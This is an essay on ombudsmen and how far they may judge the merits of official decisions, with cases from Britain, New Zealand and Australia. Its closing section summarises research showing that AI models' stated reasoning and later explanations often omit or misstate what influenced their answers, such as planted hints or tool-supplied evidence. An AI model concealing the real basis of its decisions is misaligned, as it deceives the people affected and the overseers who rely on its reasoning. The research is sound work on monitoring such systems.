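In 1995 Liverpool Football Club applied to extend a stand at its ground. The extension would have raised the roof to 15.8 metres and overshadowed the houses in Anfield Road. Similar applications had failed in 1964 and 1994. This time the council's Head of Planning recommended approval, and in October 1995 the full council agreed. A residents' group complained to the local ombudsman that the council would have dismissed any other large entertainment company that wanted to build "a 52 foot wall in front of people's homes".

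The Court of Appeal's *Liverpool City Council, R (on Application of) v Local Commissioner* (2000) sets out the ombudsman's findings. Six of the councillors who voted for the stand had season tickets, and a seventh regularly went to matches. None of them had declared this. The national code of conduct told councillors to leave the meeting if they had a "clear and substantial" interest, meaning one that members of the public who knew the facts would reasonably think might influence them. She had no doubt that the councillors' interest met this test, and observed that supporting a football club creates a much more intense loyalty than preferring one supermarket to another. She found that their failure to declare it was maladministration.

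The ombudsman also found maladministration in the way the two main parties had voted. Each had met privately beforehand to decide how to vote, Labour for the stand and the Liberal Democrats against it. In the full council, 41 Labour councillors voted for the stand and none against. Thirty Liberal Democrats voted against it and three in favour, and all three held season tickets they had not declared. The ombudsman concluded that party loyalty had influenced the result "heavily, and perhaps decisively", and had made the debate meaningless.

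Despite these two findings, she decided that the residents had suffered no injustice. The Head of Planning had properly recommended approval, and she thought the council would still have approved the application if councillors had considered it as they should have.

The ombudsman could not have learned this from the votes alone. Councillors approved the stand by 46 votes to 32, including two votes on each side from other councillors. Without the seven undeclared supporters, the result would have been 39 to 32. Three Labour councillors told the ombudsman that they would have opposed the stand in a free vote. If none of them was among the seven, moving their votes makes the result 36 to 35. A Liberal Democrat who found the stand acceptable had voted against it "with a heavy heart", and moving his vote makes it 37 to 34. A Labour councillor who had spoken against the stand stayed away from the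 vote. If she had opposed it, the result would have been 37 to 35, but nobody knows how many others would have changed sides.

The ombudsman therefore relied on the quality of the application, as judged by the council's own planning officer. This was a view about the merits, although it came from an expert. It also rather favoured the council, because a recommendation does not bind councillors and the earlier refusals suggest that a reasonable council could have refused this one too. She might instead have found that the residents had lost the chance of a fair vote.

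The judges did not have to decide whether she was right about this, because the challenge came from the council. It argued that she should have used the courts' test for bias. That test required a "real danger" of bias and was harder to meet than the code's test. Lord Justice Henry saw nothing wrong with using the code, since all councillors had declared on taking office that they would be guided by it. He doubted that the courts' test would have changed the result.

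The council also argued that the code allowed councillors to be "strongly influenced" by their party, that the ombudsman's word "heavily" meant much the same as "strongly", and that she had said only that the influence was "perhaps" decisive. Henry thought this took her words out of context. The residents and the club had both been entitled to a proper debate, and the parties had settled the outcome in advance. The court upheld both findings.

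The residents' only remedy was that the ombudsman's report named the seven councillors, as the law then normally required when a councillor broke the code. The council had issued the final planning permission in February 1997, three months before the report.

### The Balchins and the bypass

Maurice and Audrey Balchin bought a property in Wroxham, Norfolk, in 1984, when official searches showed no plans for a road nearby. Two years later the county council chose a bypass route that ran beside the property. A Conservative MP told the Commons that the plans had made the house "unsaleable and valueless" (Hansard, 1995). Mr Balchin had used the house as security for money he borrowed for his business.

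The council refused to buy the house because it did not need any of the land for the road. It later said that the purchase would set an expensive precedent. The inspector who held the public inquiry thought that in fairness somebody should urgently agree compensation, but in June 1992 the Transport Secretary approved the road without securing any. His letter contained only the standard statement that compensation was a matter for negotiation with the council.

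The Highways Act 1980 allowed a council to buy property that "is" seriously affected by roadworks. By then, a 1991 amendment had extended this power to property that "will be" seriously affected, such as the Balchins' house. Neither the department nor the council told the Balchins about the new power. In December 1992 their bank asked the council whether it had considered using the power, and the council replied that it had not.

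The Balchins complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman about the department. He found that the department had not caused them injustice by overlooking the new power, because the council would have refused to use it anyway. Mr Justice Sedley quashed this decision in 1996. According to Estates Gazette's *R v Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration, ex parte Balchin*, he held that the ombudsman could not rely on the council's negative attitude alone, but also had to ask whether that attitude was proper and whether correct advice from the department might have changed it.

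The ombudsman's second report, in July 1997, found that the department had not overlooked the power. Another judge quashed that report in 1999. As Estates Gazette explains in its report of the second case, which has the same title, some people in the department knew about the power, but the ombudsman had not established whether the officials handling the Balchins' case did. The documents made it overwhelmingly likely that they did not. His reasons for finding no injustice were also inadequate. A third successful challenge followed in 2002. Kirkham wrote in 2007 that the Balchin cases were still the only successful challenges to the Parliamentary Ombudsman.

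In October 2005 Abraham and the local ombudsman Jerry White published linked reports, hers on the department and his on the council. According to 4NI's news report *Couple win £200,000 compensation in bypass case* (2005), Abraham said the department should have given the council clearer guidance about its new power. White concluded that the council "could not reasonably have refused" to buy the house if it had considered the matter properly in October 1992.

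The first ombudsman predicted what this council would have done, and its record made a refusal likely. White instead asked what a council that had considered the matter properly could have decided. His question is better where the council's attitude is part of the complaint, because otherwise a stubborn authority could escape criticism by showing that it would have refused whatever it was told.

White also judged the merits of the council's decision. The power to buy the house was discretionary, and he decided that there was only one reasonable way to use it. The bar did not stop him, because the council had refused to buy the house without properly considering its power to do so.

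### When the result would have been the same

The High Court's *Piffs Elm* judgment quotes a further objection Sedley made to the first report. He said that because outrage at bad administration can itself be injustice, the familiar defence in legal proceedings that the outcome would have been the same anyway "does not run" before an ombudsman.

A complaint can therefore succeed even if the decision would have been the same without the maladministration, but an ombudsman need not find injustice whenever a complainant is angry. The Liverpool ombudsman, reporting the year after Sedley's ruling, found no injustice even though the residents had good reason to be outraged by the voting. On the approach in *Rapp*, a court could have overturned that conclusion only if it was irrational.

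Sedley's ruling is in some tension with Mr Justice Collins's 1998 decision that a complainant must show prejudice and not just a feeling of unfair treatment. An ombudsman can probably respect both by asking what the complainant is outraged about. People are often angry at losing even when officials have done nothing wrong. But a resident who learns that her councillors settled their votes in private, and that some of them had undeclared season tickets, is angry about the maladministration itself, and would have some reason to be even if the stand was a good idea.

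### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends largely on what would have happened without the fault.

| Without the fault | What the complainant lost | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The decision would have been different | The benefit refused, and anything that followed from the refusal | A changed decision or full compensation |
| Nobody can tell | A fair chance of a better decision | A fresh decision, or a payment for the lost chance and the uncertainty |
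| The decision would have been the same | Proper treatment, and perhaps time and effort | An apology, sometimes with a small payment |

The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2005-06* describes how an employment office overlooked a couple's entitlement to an extra allowance for carers, and they went without income support for years. Fixed rules determined what they should have received, so calculating their loss did not require judging the merits of a discretionary decision. The office paid more than £18,000 for the missing benefits and related losses, plus £500 for gross inconvenience and £200 for distress.

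Lost chances are harder to value. The Child Support Agency sent a form late to the mother of a man's children, which delayed the date from which she had to pay maintenance. The agency compensated him for the lost opportunity to receive the money. In a much larger investigation, Abraham found that misleading official information had led people to believe their workplace pensions were safe. Kirkham notes that she did not blame the government for the whole loss when schemes collapsed. She found that the injustice the government had caused was the loss of members' opportunities to protect themselves.

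A fresh decision could no longer help the Balchins, because the council had abandoned the bypass in 1996 and the couple had sold their house. According to The Independent's *Couple win £200,000 after 20-year fight over bypass*, the house had been worth £435,000 and sold for £240,000. The ombudsmen held the council and the department equally responsible and recommended that each pay £100,000. Both agreed, and the council's chief executive apologised.

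### Why the decision usually goes back

Where a fresh decision is still possible, ombudsmen generally ask the public body to make it, partly for legal reasons. In England, according to the High Court's judgment in *Piffs Elm*, an ombudsman's investigation of a council does not affect any action the council has taken or its power to take more. The ombudsman cannot act in the council's place, for example by granting planning permission or buying a house. After an adverse report, the council has three months to say what it will do. If the ombudsman is dissatisfied, he can issue a further report with recommendations, and finally require the council to publish a statement.

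Kirkham thinks this arrangement is deliberate and mostly sensible. An ombudsman's report can have large effects on policy, and leaving the final decision to the public body keeps it politically answerable for the result. Officials may also cooperate more readily with an investigator who cannot take the decision away from them. By 2007 the Parliamentary Ombudsman had told Parliament only four times that a department was failing to remedy an injustice. A case about pensions was the only one in which the government still refused suitable redress after the select committee had backed her.

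A new decision may also affect people who did not complain. If the Liverpool ombudsman had been able to cancel the permission for the stand, the club would have lost it despite having done nothing wrong. A fresh vote would at least have let the council hear from both sides.

Sending a decision back can also correct errors the ombudsman has not identified. A profoundly deaf man whose first language was British Sign Language was refused disability living allowance in 1999 and 2001. The ombudsman's office gave the agency responsible more information about his circumstances. The agency then accepted that both decisions were wrong because the official had not fully considered his deafness or the fact that he was still in full-time education. The office therefore did not have to decide the claim itself. The agency paid him about £9,500 with interest, and £250 for inconvenience.

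The weakness of this remedy is that a body asked to review its decision may reach the same one again and write it up better. In the Sachsenhausen case, George Brown went through the papers three times without changing his mind, because the file still lacked the survivors' evidence. A review does little good unless it corrects the fault the ombudsman found. In Liverpool, that would have meant a vote without the seven councillors and without an agreed party line.

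Lara Hall and Damian Murray each raised safeguarding concerns with the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission handled their concerns, according to *High Court refuses Charity Commission's judicial review in safeguarding dispute* (2026), an article by the barristers' chambers 1 Crown Office Row. The Commission looked at the cases again, but the ombudsman was not satisfied, and the dispute reached the courts in 2026.

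An internal reviewer at the Commission re-examined both complaints and wrote a ten-page report on each. But Local Government Lawyer's *Charity Commission loses judicial review bid over Ombudsman plans to report failures* notes that the reviews referred to "sensitive" reports that the Commission did not give to the complainants. Complainants cannot easily tell whether a second decision is better than the first if they cannot see the material behind it. The ombudsman concluded that the injustice to both complainants was still unremedied, and decided to lay special reports before Parliament.

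The Commission went to court in May 2025 to challenge that decision. In September a parliamentary motion required the ombudsman to lay reports on both cases before the House of Commons anyway, so that a committee of MPs could consider them. On 6 March 2026, Mr Justice Fordham refused the Commission permission to proceed in the High Court case *Charity Commission for England and Wales v Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). Although the ombudsman could not make the Commission review the complaints a third time, MPs could ask the Commission why it had not handled them better.

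## Ombudsmen who are allowed to judge the decision itself

The British ombudsman could report the Charity Commission to Parliament only after finding maladministration in how it handled the two complaints. In New Zealand, an ombudsman can criticise a decision without finding any fault in how officials made it. The grounds for doing so first appeared in the *Parliamentary Commissioner (Ombudsman) Act 1962*, five years before the British Act. The *Ombudsmen Act 1975* replaced that law but kept the grounds almost unchanged.

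Under section 22 of the 1975 Act, an ombudsman can report that a decision:

- appears to have been contrary to law;
- was unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory, or followed a law or practice that is or may be any of these;
- rested on a mistake of law or fact, even in part;
- "was wrong".

Under a separate subsection on discretionary powers, the ombudsman can report that officials used such a power for an improper purpose or on irrelevant grounds, or that they should have given reasons. Sir Edmund Compton would have recognised these as faults of process. But an ombudsman who thinks a decision was unjust or wrong can report this without finding any of these faults.

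In Lord Gardiner's example of the invalid carriages, a New Zealand ombudsman could have reported that the ministry should have put the worst injured first, and recommended that it change its decision. The ministry could still have refused, because the ombudsman can only recommend.

In *The New Zealand Ombudsman* (1981), the former Swedish chief ombudsman Ulf Lundvik explains that New Zealand's National Party promised a "Citizens Appeal Authority" at the 1960 election, which would let anyone concerned in an administrative decision have it reviewed. The party won, but the law it passed gave the new ombudsman no power to reverse decisions.

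New Zealand's ombudsmen cannot normally investigate a decision if the complainant has a right to appeal on the merits to a court or tribunal. Otherwise the ombudsman does both jobs that Sir John Whyatt wanted to divide between a commissioner and tribunals, and so could deal with many of the complaints that no body in Britain had the power to hear.

British ministers thought that reviewing discretionary decisions would need an enormous staff. New Zealand's ombudsman started with a staff of four and had 11 by March 1976. According to Lundvik, the office had by then received 12,091 complaints in thirteen and a half years. It turned away 3,942 because they were outside its powers and investigated 5,185. It found 1,220 of those it investigated justified, just under a quarter. The power to judge merits did not overwhelm the office, although the comparison with Britain is limited because New Zealand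 had only about three million people.

### What the office does with the word "wrong"

New Zealand's ombudsmen have used their wide powers cautiously. In a 2014 opinion, *Complaint about Council’s investigation into a councillor’s alleged breaches*, Dame Beverley Wakem, then Chief Ombudsman, wrote that her investigation was "not an appeal process" and that she would not generally substitute her judgment for the decision-maker's. She looked at both the substance of a decision and the procedure behind it, then asked whether officials had arrived at the decision properly and whether they could reasonably have made it.

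The complainant was Anne Hunt, a councillor in Horowhenua whom the council had censured for passing on confidential information. A committee of the mayor, the deputy mayor and a solicitor had handled the allegations. The solicitor investigated and wrote the report alone, but the other two took part in the committee's decisions. Hunt's lawyer said the mayor had often criticised Hunt in public and had called for her to resign.

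Wakem found no actual conflict of interest, but she found that a fair-minded observer might doubt whether the two men were impartial, which made it unreasonable for them to take part. Having decided this, she gave no opinion on whether the committee could reasonably have accepted the solicitor's conclusions. A British ombudsman could have written much the same report, and the one who investigated Liverpool's football stand wrote a similar one.

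More recently, John Allen, the current Chief Ombudsman, applied a similar test when he investigated the national health service's failure to carry out safety checks on people working with children. The test in *Administration of children’s safety checks by Health New Zealand* (2025) is whether the body reached its decision properly, whether the decision was lawful, and whether the body could reasonably have made it. Allen commented that it was "wrong, and concerning" that nobody had noticed the problem for nine years, but his formal finding was that the health service and several of the boards that preceded it had acted contrary to law. They had breached a clear legal duty, so he did not need to rely on the broader ground.

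The ombudsman more regularly considers whether a decision was "wrong" in complaints about refusals to release official information, which he hears under a separate law. In a letter to a research institute, the Office of the Ombudsman (2025) said it considers whether the law allowed the refusal, or whether the decision was "unreasonable or wrong". A statute lists the permitted reasons for refusing, so the ombudsman can judge a refusal against those reasons rather than rely on his own preference.

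In other cases the office has chosen not to judge the merits. The ombudsman found that the Department of Conservation had acted unreasonably when it ended, without notice, an established practice on which another party relied. But according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Department of Conservation unreasonable to cease administrative practice without notice*, he did not consider whether the department had been right to end the practice.

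The ombudsman does sometimes judge the decision itself. A school board excluded a student who had admitted bringing marijuana to school. The board considered this gross misconduct and was worried about other students and the school's reputation. According to *The Ombudsman*, by the law firm Edmonds Judd, the ombudsman concluded that the exclusion itself was unreasonable. The firm nevertheless presents the case as an example of scrutinising process, which suggests that process and merits are hard to separate even where the law does not require separating them.

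In a similar, older case, the navy refused compensation to the widow of an officer killed by explosives in a 1955 exercise. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, uses the case to illustrate the ombudsman's power to challenge decisions that are lawful but wrong by other standards. But the ombudsman found that the navy had made unqualified people do dangerous work, which was a bad administrative practice.

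An ombudsman who examines the substance of a decision may also support it. In 2026 Allen reviewed how the Ministry of Education handled claims under its sensitive claims scheme. According to Scoop's *Ombudsman Publishes Findings On Ministry Of Education Sensitive Claims Scheme*, he thought the ministry had applied the standard of proof reasonably, but suggested that it better explain its decisions to claimants.

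These cases are too few to show how often the office relies on each ground, but they suggest that in practice its test is closer to whether a reasonable body could have made the decision than to whether the decision was right. One likely reason is that ombudsmen depend on persuasion. Sir Brian Elwood, Chief Ombudsman in 2001, said in his Tokyo lecture *The Classical Ombudsman* that public bodies had rejected only one formal recommendation in nearly 12,000 investigations over two years. He argued that the measure of an investigation was whether the parties accepted its conclusions. An ombudsman who regularly called defensible decisions wrong would soon find public bodies harder to persuade.

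The wide wording may still help by preventing arguments about what an ombudsman is allowed to say. Eastleigh council could go to court and claim that its ombudsman had improperly questioned the merits of its decision. A New Zealand council would have little chance with that argument, because the ombudsman there may judge the merits. The 1975 Act also prevents courts from reviewing an ombudsman's decisions except for lack of jurisdiction.

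### Australia and the Nordic countries

Australia's federal law follows New Zealand's closely. Section 15 of the *Ombudsman Act 1976* has the same grounds of illegality, injustice and mistake. Its last ground is action that was "otherwise, in all the circumstances, wrong". "Otherwise" suggests a reserve ground for decisions that the rest of the list does not catch, and "in all the circumstances" suggests that the ombudsman should consider what the official was facing at the time.

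The Australian provisions on discretion are slightly fuller. They let the ombudsman object when officials ignored a relevant consideration, as well as when they considered an irrelevant one.

| | Britain | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in how officials used a discretion | Yes, as maladministration | Yes, under specific grounds | Yes, under specific grounds |
| Harsh rule, correctly applied | May ask for a review, on the committee's 1968 advice | May report that the rule is unjust | May report that the rule is unjust |
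| Discretionary decision made without fault | May not question its merits | May report that it was wrong | May report that it was wrong |

The Nordic ombudsmen, on whom all these offices were loosely modelled, have never been courts of appeal either. Lundvik points out that none of them can reverse a decision or order a remedy. Sweden's first ombudsman checked whether officials and judges obeyed the law, and his successors still concentrate on legality and procedure. They can call an action unlawful or inappropriate, but they seldom question a choice that the law leaves to an official.

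Denmark's ombudsman asks whether an authority has broken the law or otherwise made errors in carrying out its duties, and generally leaves the weighing of lawful considerations to the authority. Norway's law is more explicit about discretion and lets its ombudsman criticise a decision as "clearly unreasonable" or as clearly in conflict with good administrative practice. Lord Reay proposed something close to this in 1967. The Norwegian ombudsman can therefore criticise a terrible decision without inferring a hidden fault from it, but the word "clearly" discourages him from criticising one he merely dislikes.

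### Why Britain kept "maladministration"

JUSTICE wanted Britain to move in the same direction. Its 1977 pamphlet *Our Fettered Ombudsman* proposed replacing the test of maladministration with one of unreasonable, unjust or oppressive action. The select committee of MPs considered the pamphlet in its review of the office's first decade, and the Commons debated the results on 1 December 1978.

The committee did not want the change. Its chairman, the Conservative MP Antony Buck, told the House that successive committees had interpreted "maladministration" broadly and that the word was no impediment (Hansard, 1978). When another MP asked whether the public understood the term, Buck admitted it was difficult to define and offered "muck-up" as the nearest polite equivalent. Kenneth Baker, another Conservative, thought Crossman's list was already wide enough.

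Two former chairmen of the committee explained how broadly they thought "maladministration" could be interpreted. One of them, Michael Stewart, who had written the 1964 *New Statesman* article in favour of a broader role, praised what he called "constructive maladministration", under which an obviously bad result is enough to show that someone was at fault. Lawyers call something "constructive" when they treat it as present whether or not anyone has proved it. Stewart's version of the 1968 advice, like Geoffrey Marshall's, changed "might infer" to something like "must".

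The other was Charles Fletcher-Cooke, a Conservative. He argued that a decision so bad that no reasonable man could have come to it raised a point of law and was therefore maladministration. He admitted that the argument might be "difficult always to justify", but thought it was on the right lines. Stewart was using the evidence reading, while Fletcher-Cooke came close to the quality reading. Neither seems to have thought the difference mattered, since both reached the result they wanted without changing the Act.

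Fletcher-Cooke also gave the best reason for changing it. He said that someone who complains about a wrong decision wants a right one, and feels that nobody has heard his appeal when the ombudsman replies that there was no delay, concealment or improper step. A broad reading could do little for people deciding whether to complain when it was known mainly to the committee and the ombudsman.

The committee cared more about letting the ombudsman inspect whole areas of a department's work, see some Cabinet papers, and tell Parliament when legislation caused unforeseen injustice. Stewart said that MPs would have resented this last power in 1967, but had since learned to trust the office. Under it, the ombudsman could say that a department had applied the law correctly and carefully, but that the law was not producing what Parliament wanted. This went further than the 1968 advice on departmental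 rules.

JUSTICE's proposal therefore failed largely because the MPs closest to the office thought it unnecessary. Kirkham found that calls for a wider mandate had become much less prominent by 2007, because people had come to appreciate how broadly "maladministration" could be interpreted. This is a reasonable explanation of why the campaign faded, but a weaker defence of the existing law. Ombudsmen don't have to interpret the term broadly, and Kirkham doubted whether any had really acted on the advice that Stewart and Fletcher-Cooke were praising.

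### The exception for clinical judgment

The committee did want one kind of decision opened to review, namely clinical judgments about diagnosis and treatment. Parliament had excluded these from investigation when it created a health service ombudsman in 1973. That exclusion was stricter than the merits bar, which does not prevent an investigation.

In the 1978 debate, MPs gave several reasons for removing the exclusion. Ivor Clemitson, a Labour member of the committee, said the line between clinical judgment and administrative matters was not always clear, and that some doctors used the phrase "clinical judgment" to cover everything they did. A patient's main alternative was to sue, which many people could not or would not do. He thought few of them were mainly interested in money. Baker said his own family had wanted the facts about a hospital incident but could not "break through the consolidated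 ranks of the medical profession".

Doctors reacted badly to the proposal. Buck tried to reassure them that the ombudsman would sit with medical experts chosen by the relevant professional body, much as some judges sit with expert advisers. The ombudsman would not condemn a doctor who had applied his mind properly and made a genuine mistake that was obvious only with hindsight. This standard was still partly a test of process, because it depended on whether the doctor had thought about the case properly.

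The Health Service Commissioners (Amendment) Act 1996 eventually removed the exclusion and disapplied the merits bar to the extent that a decision resulted from clinical judgment. A 1997 order similarly extended the Northern Ireland ombudsman's powers over health care. A health ombudsman could now say that a doctor had made the wrong diagnosis, even if the doctor had read every note and considered every relevant fact.

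An ombudsman can reject a clinical decision without relying on a personal opinion, at least where the standards are clear, because doctors work to published guidelines and other doctors can say whether a treatment was acceptable. Most ministerial choices lack comparable standards. An ombudsman would have had no such body of knowledge to draw on in judging whether Gardiner's new town belonged at place A or place B.

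The courts have since limited how ombudsmen use these powers. In the 2016 case *JR55*, the Northern Ireland ombudsman had recommended that a general practitioner pay £10,000 over the care of a patient who had died. The UK Supreme Court held that the ombudsman had no power to recommend such a payment by an individual doctor, but could still criticise the care.

*Miller v Health Service Commissioner for England* (2018) concerned the standard an ombudsman applies. The ombudsman had upheld a complaint against two general practitioners after comparing their care with her office's idea of good practice. The Court of Appeal ruled for the doctors. It accepted that an ombudsman may choose the standard, as the High Court had in *Rapp*, but found this one incoherent because it contained no measure of what a reasonable or responsible doctor would do. The standard required something like perfection, and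 the result could depend on which medical adviser the ombudsman consulted.

This is Gardiner's objection to reviewing merits, in a professional setting. Expertise does not remove it when experts disagree.

After the judgment, the ombudsman's office adopted a published clinical standard. Under this standard, the office considers what good care would have been in the circumstances, using sources such as national guidelines, the rules of professional regulators and established practice. It asks the clinicians which standards they relied on and, if they departed from the relevant guidance, why. An adviser helps the investigator interpret this material.

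Suppose a guideline recommends either of two drugs for an infection. If a doctor prescribes one and the ombudsman's adviser would have prescribed the other, there is no fault, because both are good practice. But if the guideline says that a patient with certain symptoms should go to hospital the same day, and the doctor sends her home without a reason, the ombudsman can find that the decision itself was wrong. The finding may be different if the notes show that the doctor advised her to go and she refused.

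The investigator in this example judges the decision itself as well as the steps that led to it, but never has to ask what the adviser would have done. The standard also existed before anyone knew how the patient would do, which gives some protection against outcome bias.

The method is weakest where the guidelines are sparse or conflicting. The ombudsman must then rely on an adviser's account of established practice, and the result may again depend on who gives the advice. A second adviser would help, but two doctors may agree only because they share a preference.

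### Do wider powers bring deeper review?

Kirkham doubted that more detailed statutes in other countries had led to more intense scrutiny. He thought the attitude of the person in office was perhaps the most important limit on what an ombudsman achieved. New Zealand's cases give his view some support, since its ombudsmen have chosen a test narrower than their powers.

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A largely automated system compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply further details, the system could divide the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

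Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages her earnings over 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 as income in each fortnight for which she reported none. It then bills her for benefits she was entitled to. The arithmetic is correct, but annual income does not show what she earned in a particular fortnight.

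After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers Australia's federal government, published a report on the scheme in April 2017. The office examined how the department had introduced the system and treated the people affected. It criticised unclear letters, poor explanations and inadequate help for people who struggled to find old payslips. It accepted that the system could calculate a debt accurately if someone entered the right income details, and recommended improvements.

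The report did not decide the most important question about the scheme, which was whether the government could lawfully raise a debt from averaged income when it had no better evidence. Ministers and officials later cited the report to defend the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was not valid, and in 2020 it announced refunds of about A$720 million.

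The ombudsman already had the power to consider that question. The first ground in section 15 is that an action appears to have been contrary to law, and later grounds include action that was unreasonable, unjust or simply wrong. Yet the office mostly criticised letters, planning and customer service, all of which a British ombudsman could have criticised as maladministration.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that much of the explanation was that officials had misled the ombudsman's investigators about how the scheme had developed and whether it was lawful. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law.

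This one failure does not show that the wording of a statute makes no difference, or how ombudsmen behave in ordinary cases. An office with accurate information might have used its powers fully. But the investigators knew that the system averaged income, and could have worked through an example like the one above without seeing any legal advice. They could at least have said that the lawfulness of the method was unresolved and that somebody independent should settle it.

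The Royal Commission recommended that department heads have a statutory duty to ensure their staff help the ombudsman with investigations. The duty was meant to give investigators a better chance of finding out what the departments already knew. It would not have changed the grounds on which the ombudsman could criticise the scheme.

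## Finding out how an AI system reached its decision

Anyone investigating Robodebt could have checked its averaging by hand, because the rule was a short piece of arithmetic that somebody had written down. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contains no such rule. It produces its output a fragment at a time by calculating with billions of numbers, which were set by training on an enormous amount of text rather than chosen by a person. If a council used such a model to decide who gets priority housing, nobody at the council could point to the rule that refused a particular applicant.

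An investigator who may not question the merits of an AI system's refusal has to find out how the system reached it, and so depends on whatever evidence of the process survives.

### The record of a decision

Most of this evidence has a counterpart in an official's file.

| | An official | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Circulars, guidance, a manager's advice | The text that the council and its supplier wrote for the model |
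| Documents | Everything on the file, read or unread | The text that the system passed to the model |
| Inquiries | Letters and notes of calls | A log of searches and of requests to other programs (tool calls), with the results |
| Reasons at the time | Minutes and notes | Stated reasoning, the text in which a model sets out its reasons before or with its answer |
| Decision | A letter | The output |
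| Reasons given later | An interview | Answers to further questions |

In some ways the AI record is better. Sir Edmund Compton's investigation of the Sachsenhausen case took months, and part of the work was establishing what officials had collected and what ministers had seen. A complete log would show at once whether a doctor's letter was in the text that reached the model, whether a search had returned another applicant's record, or whether a program had cut off a long report halfway. An investigator can find these ordinary process faults without understanding how the model works.

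Investigators can learn much less from the log about how the model weighed what it received. The log may show that the model received the doctor's letter, but not that the letter affected the answer. The model's stated reasoning might show whether it did, but investigators cannot always get it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, reports that OpenAI charged for the internal reasoning of the models tested but never released the text, supplying at most a short summary that was often empty.

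### Asking for reasons afterwards

An ombudsman who finds a gap in the file can interview the official, although this evidence is imperfect too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people readily give reasons for their choices that do not reflect how they chose. But an official may remember a telephone call that nobody noted, and an investigator can check that memory against other witnesses' accounts.

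A model normally keeps no memory of its past decisions. An investigator who wants one explained has to supply the old record, and the model generates new text from it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this explanation comes from a separate calculation, which starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that it draws on whatever produced the answer. The model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone, as an outsider could.

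One experiment shows how convincing such a story can be. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess which text a teenager had written, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most insightful explanations. In 68 of 114 sessions it used a word such as "stereotype", mostly about its own reasoning. Yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence.

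Models also misreport which factor mattered most. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) used a model's choices in a hospital setting to infer which of six factors carried the most weight. This reconstruction predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's further choices, but GPT-5-mini named the same factor as decisive only 64.4% of the time.

Other evidence is more favourable to self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests the first had some access to information an outsider lacks. Models showed no such advantage in another experiment on judgments about grammar. A system's later explanation of its decision can therefore suggest what to test, but it would be a poor basis for a finding.

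### Does the stated reasoning mention what mattered?

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a more promising source, because the answer may depend on it. Researchers call the degree to which this reasoning describes what determined the answer its "faithfulness". They measure it by introducing an influence on the answer themselves, so that they know what determined it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

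Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from an answer key accessed without authorisation. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and used another AI model to judge whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

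This produced 10,276 influenced answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Among the models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hints, it was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025, but this does not show that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge may have applied a looser standard.

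The results depend a good deal on what counts as an acknowledgment. Under a second method, any reasoning that contained certain key phrases counted, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but much less often gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. An ombudsman reading an official's minute would also care whether the official had only mentioned something or had given it as a reason for the decision.

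Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer a user would see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A complainant who receives only the decision letter may therefore see no sign of an influence that is openly stated in the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to casework than multiple-choice questions with planted hints. It tested 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions with no single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers supplied evidence of the user's own preferences, either as a summary or as raw emails or browsing history, and put it in the user's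 message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to follow it.

All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came through a tool call than when the same words appeared in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also all stated it less often for raw documents than for summaries. A system that decides housing applications would probably get most of its information from documents and searches, so its reasoning may be least complete about the material an investigator most needs to trace.

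Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tool results in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning covered messages less completely.

### When the reasoning helps

Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps a reviewer. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to judge whether an answer had followed a preference, with and without the reasoning. With all the material, including the reasoning, it ranked an answer that had followed the preference above one that had not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reasoning added only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker reviewer,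 GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the reasoning in every condition.

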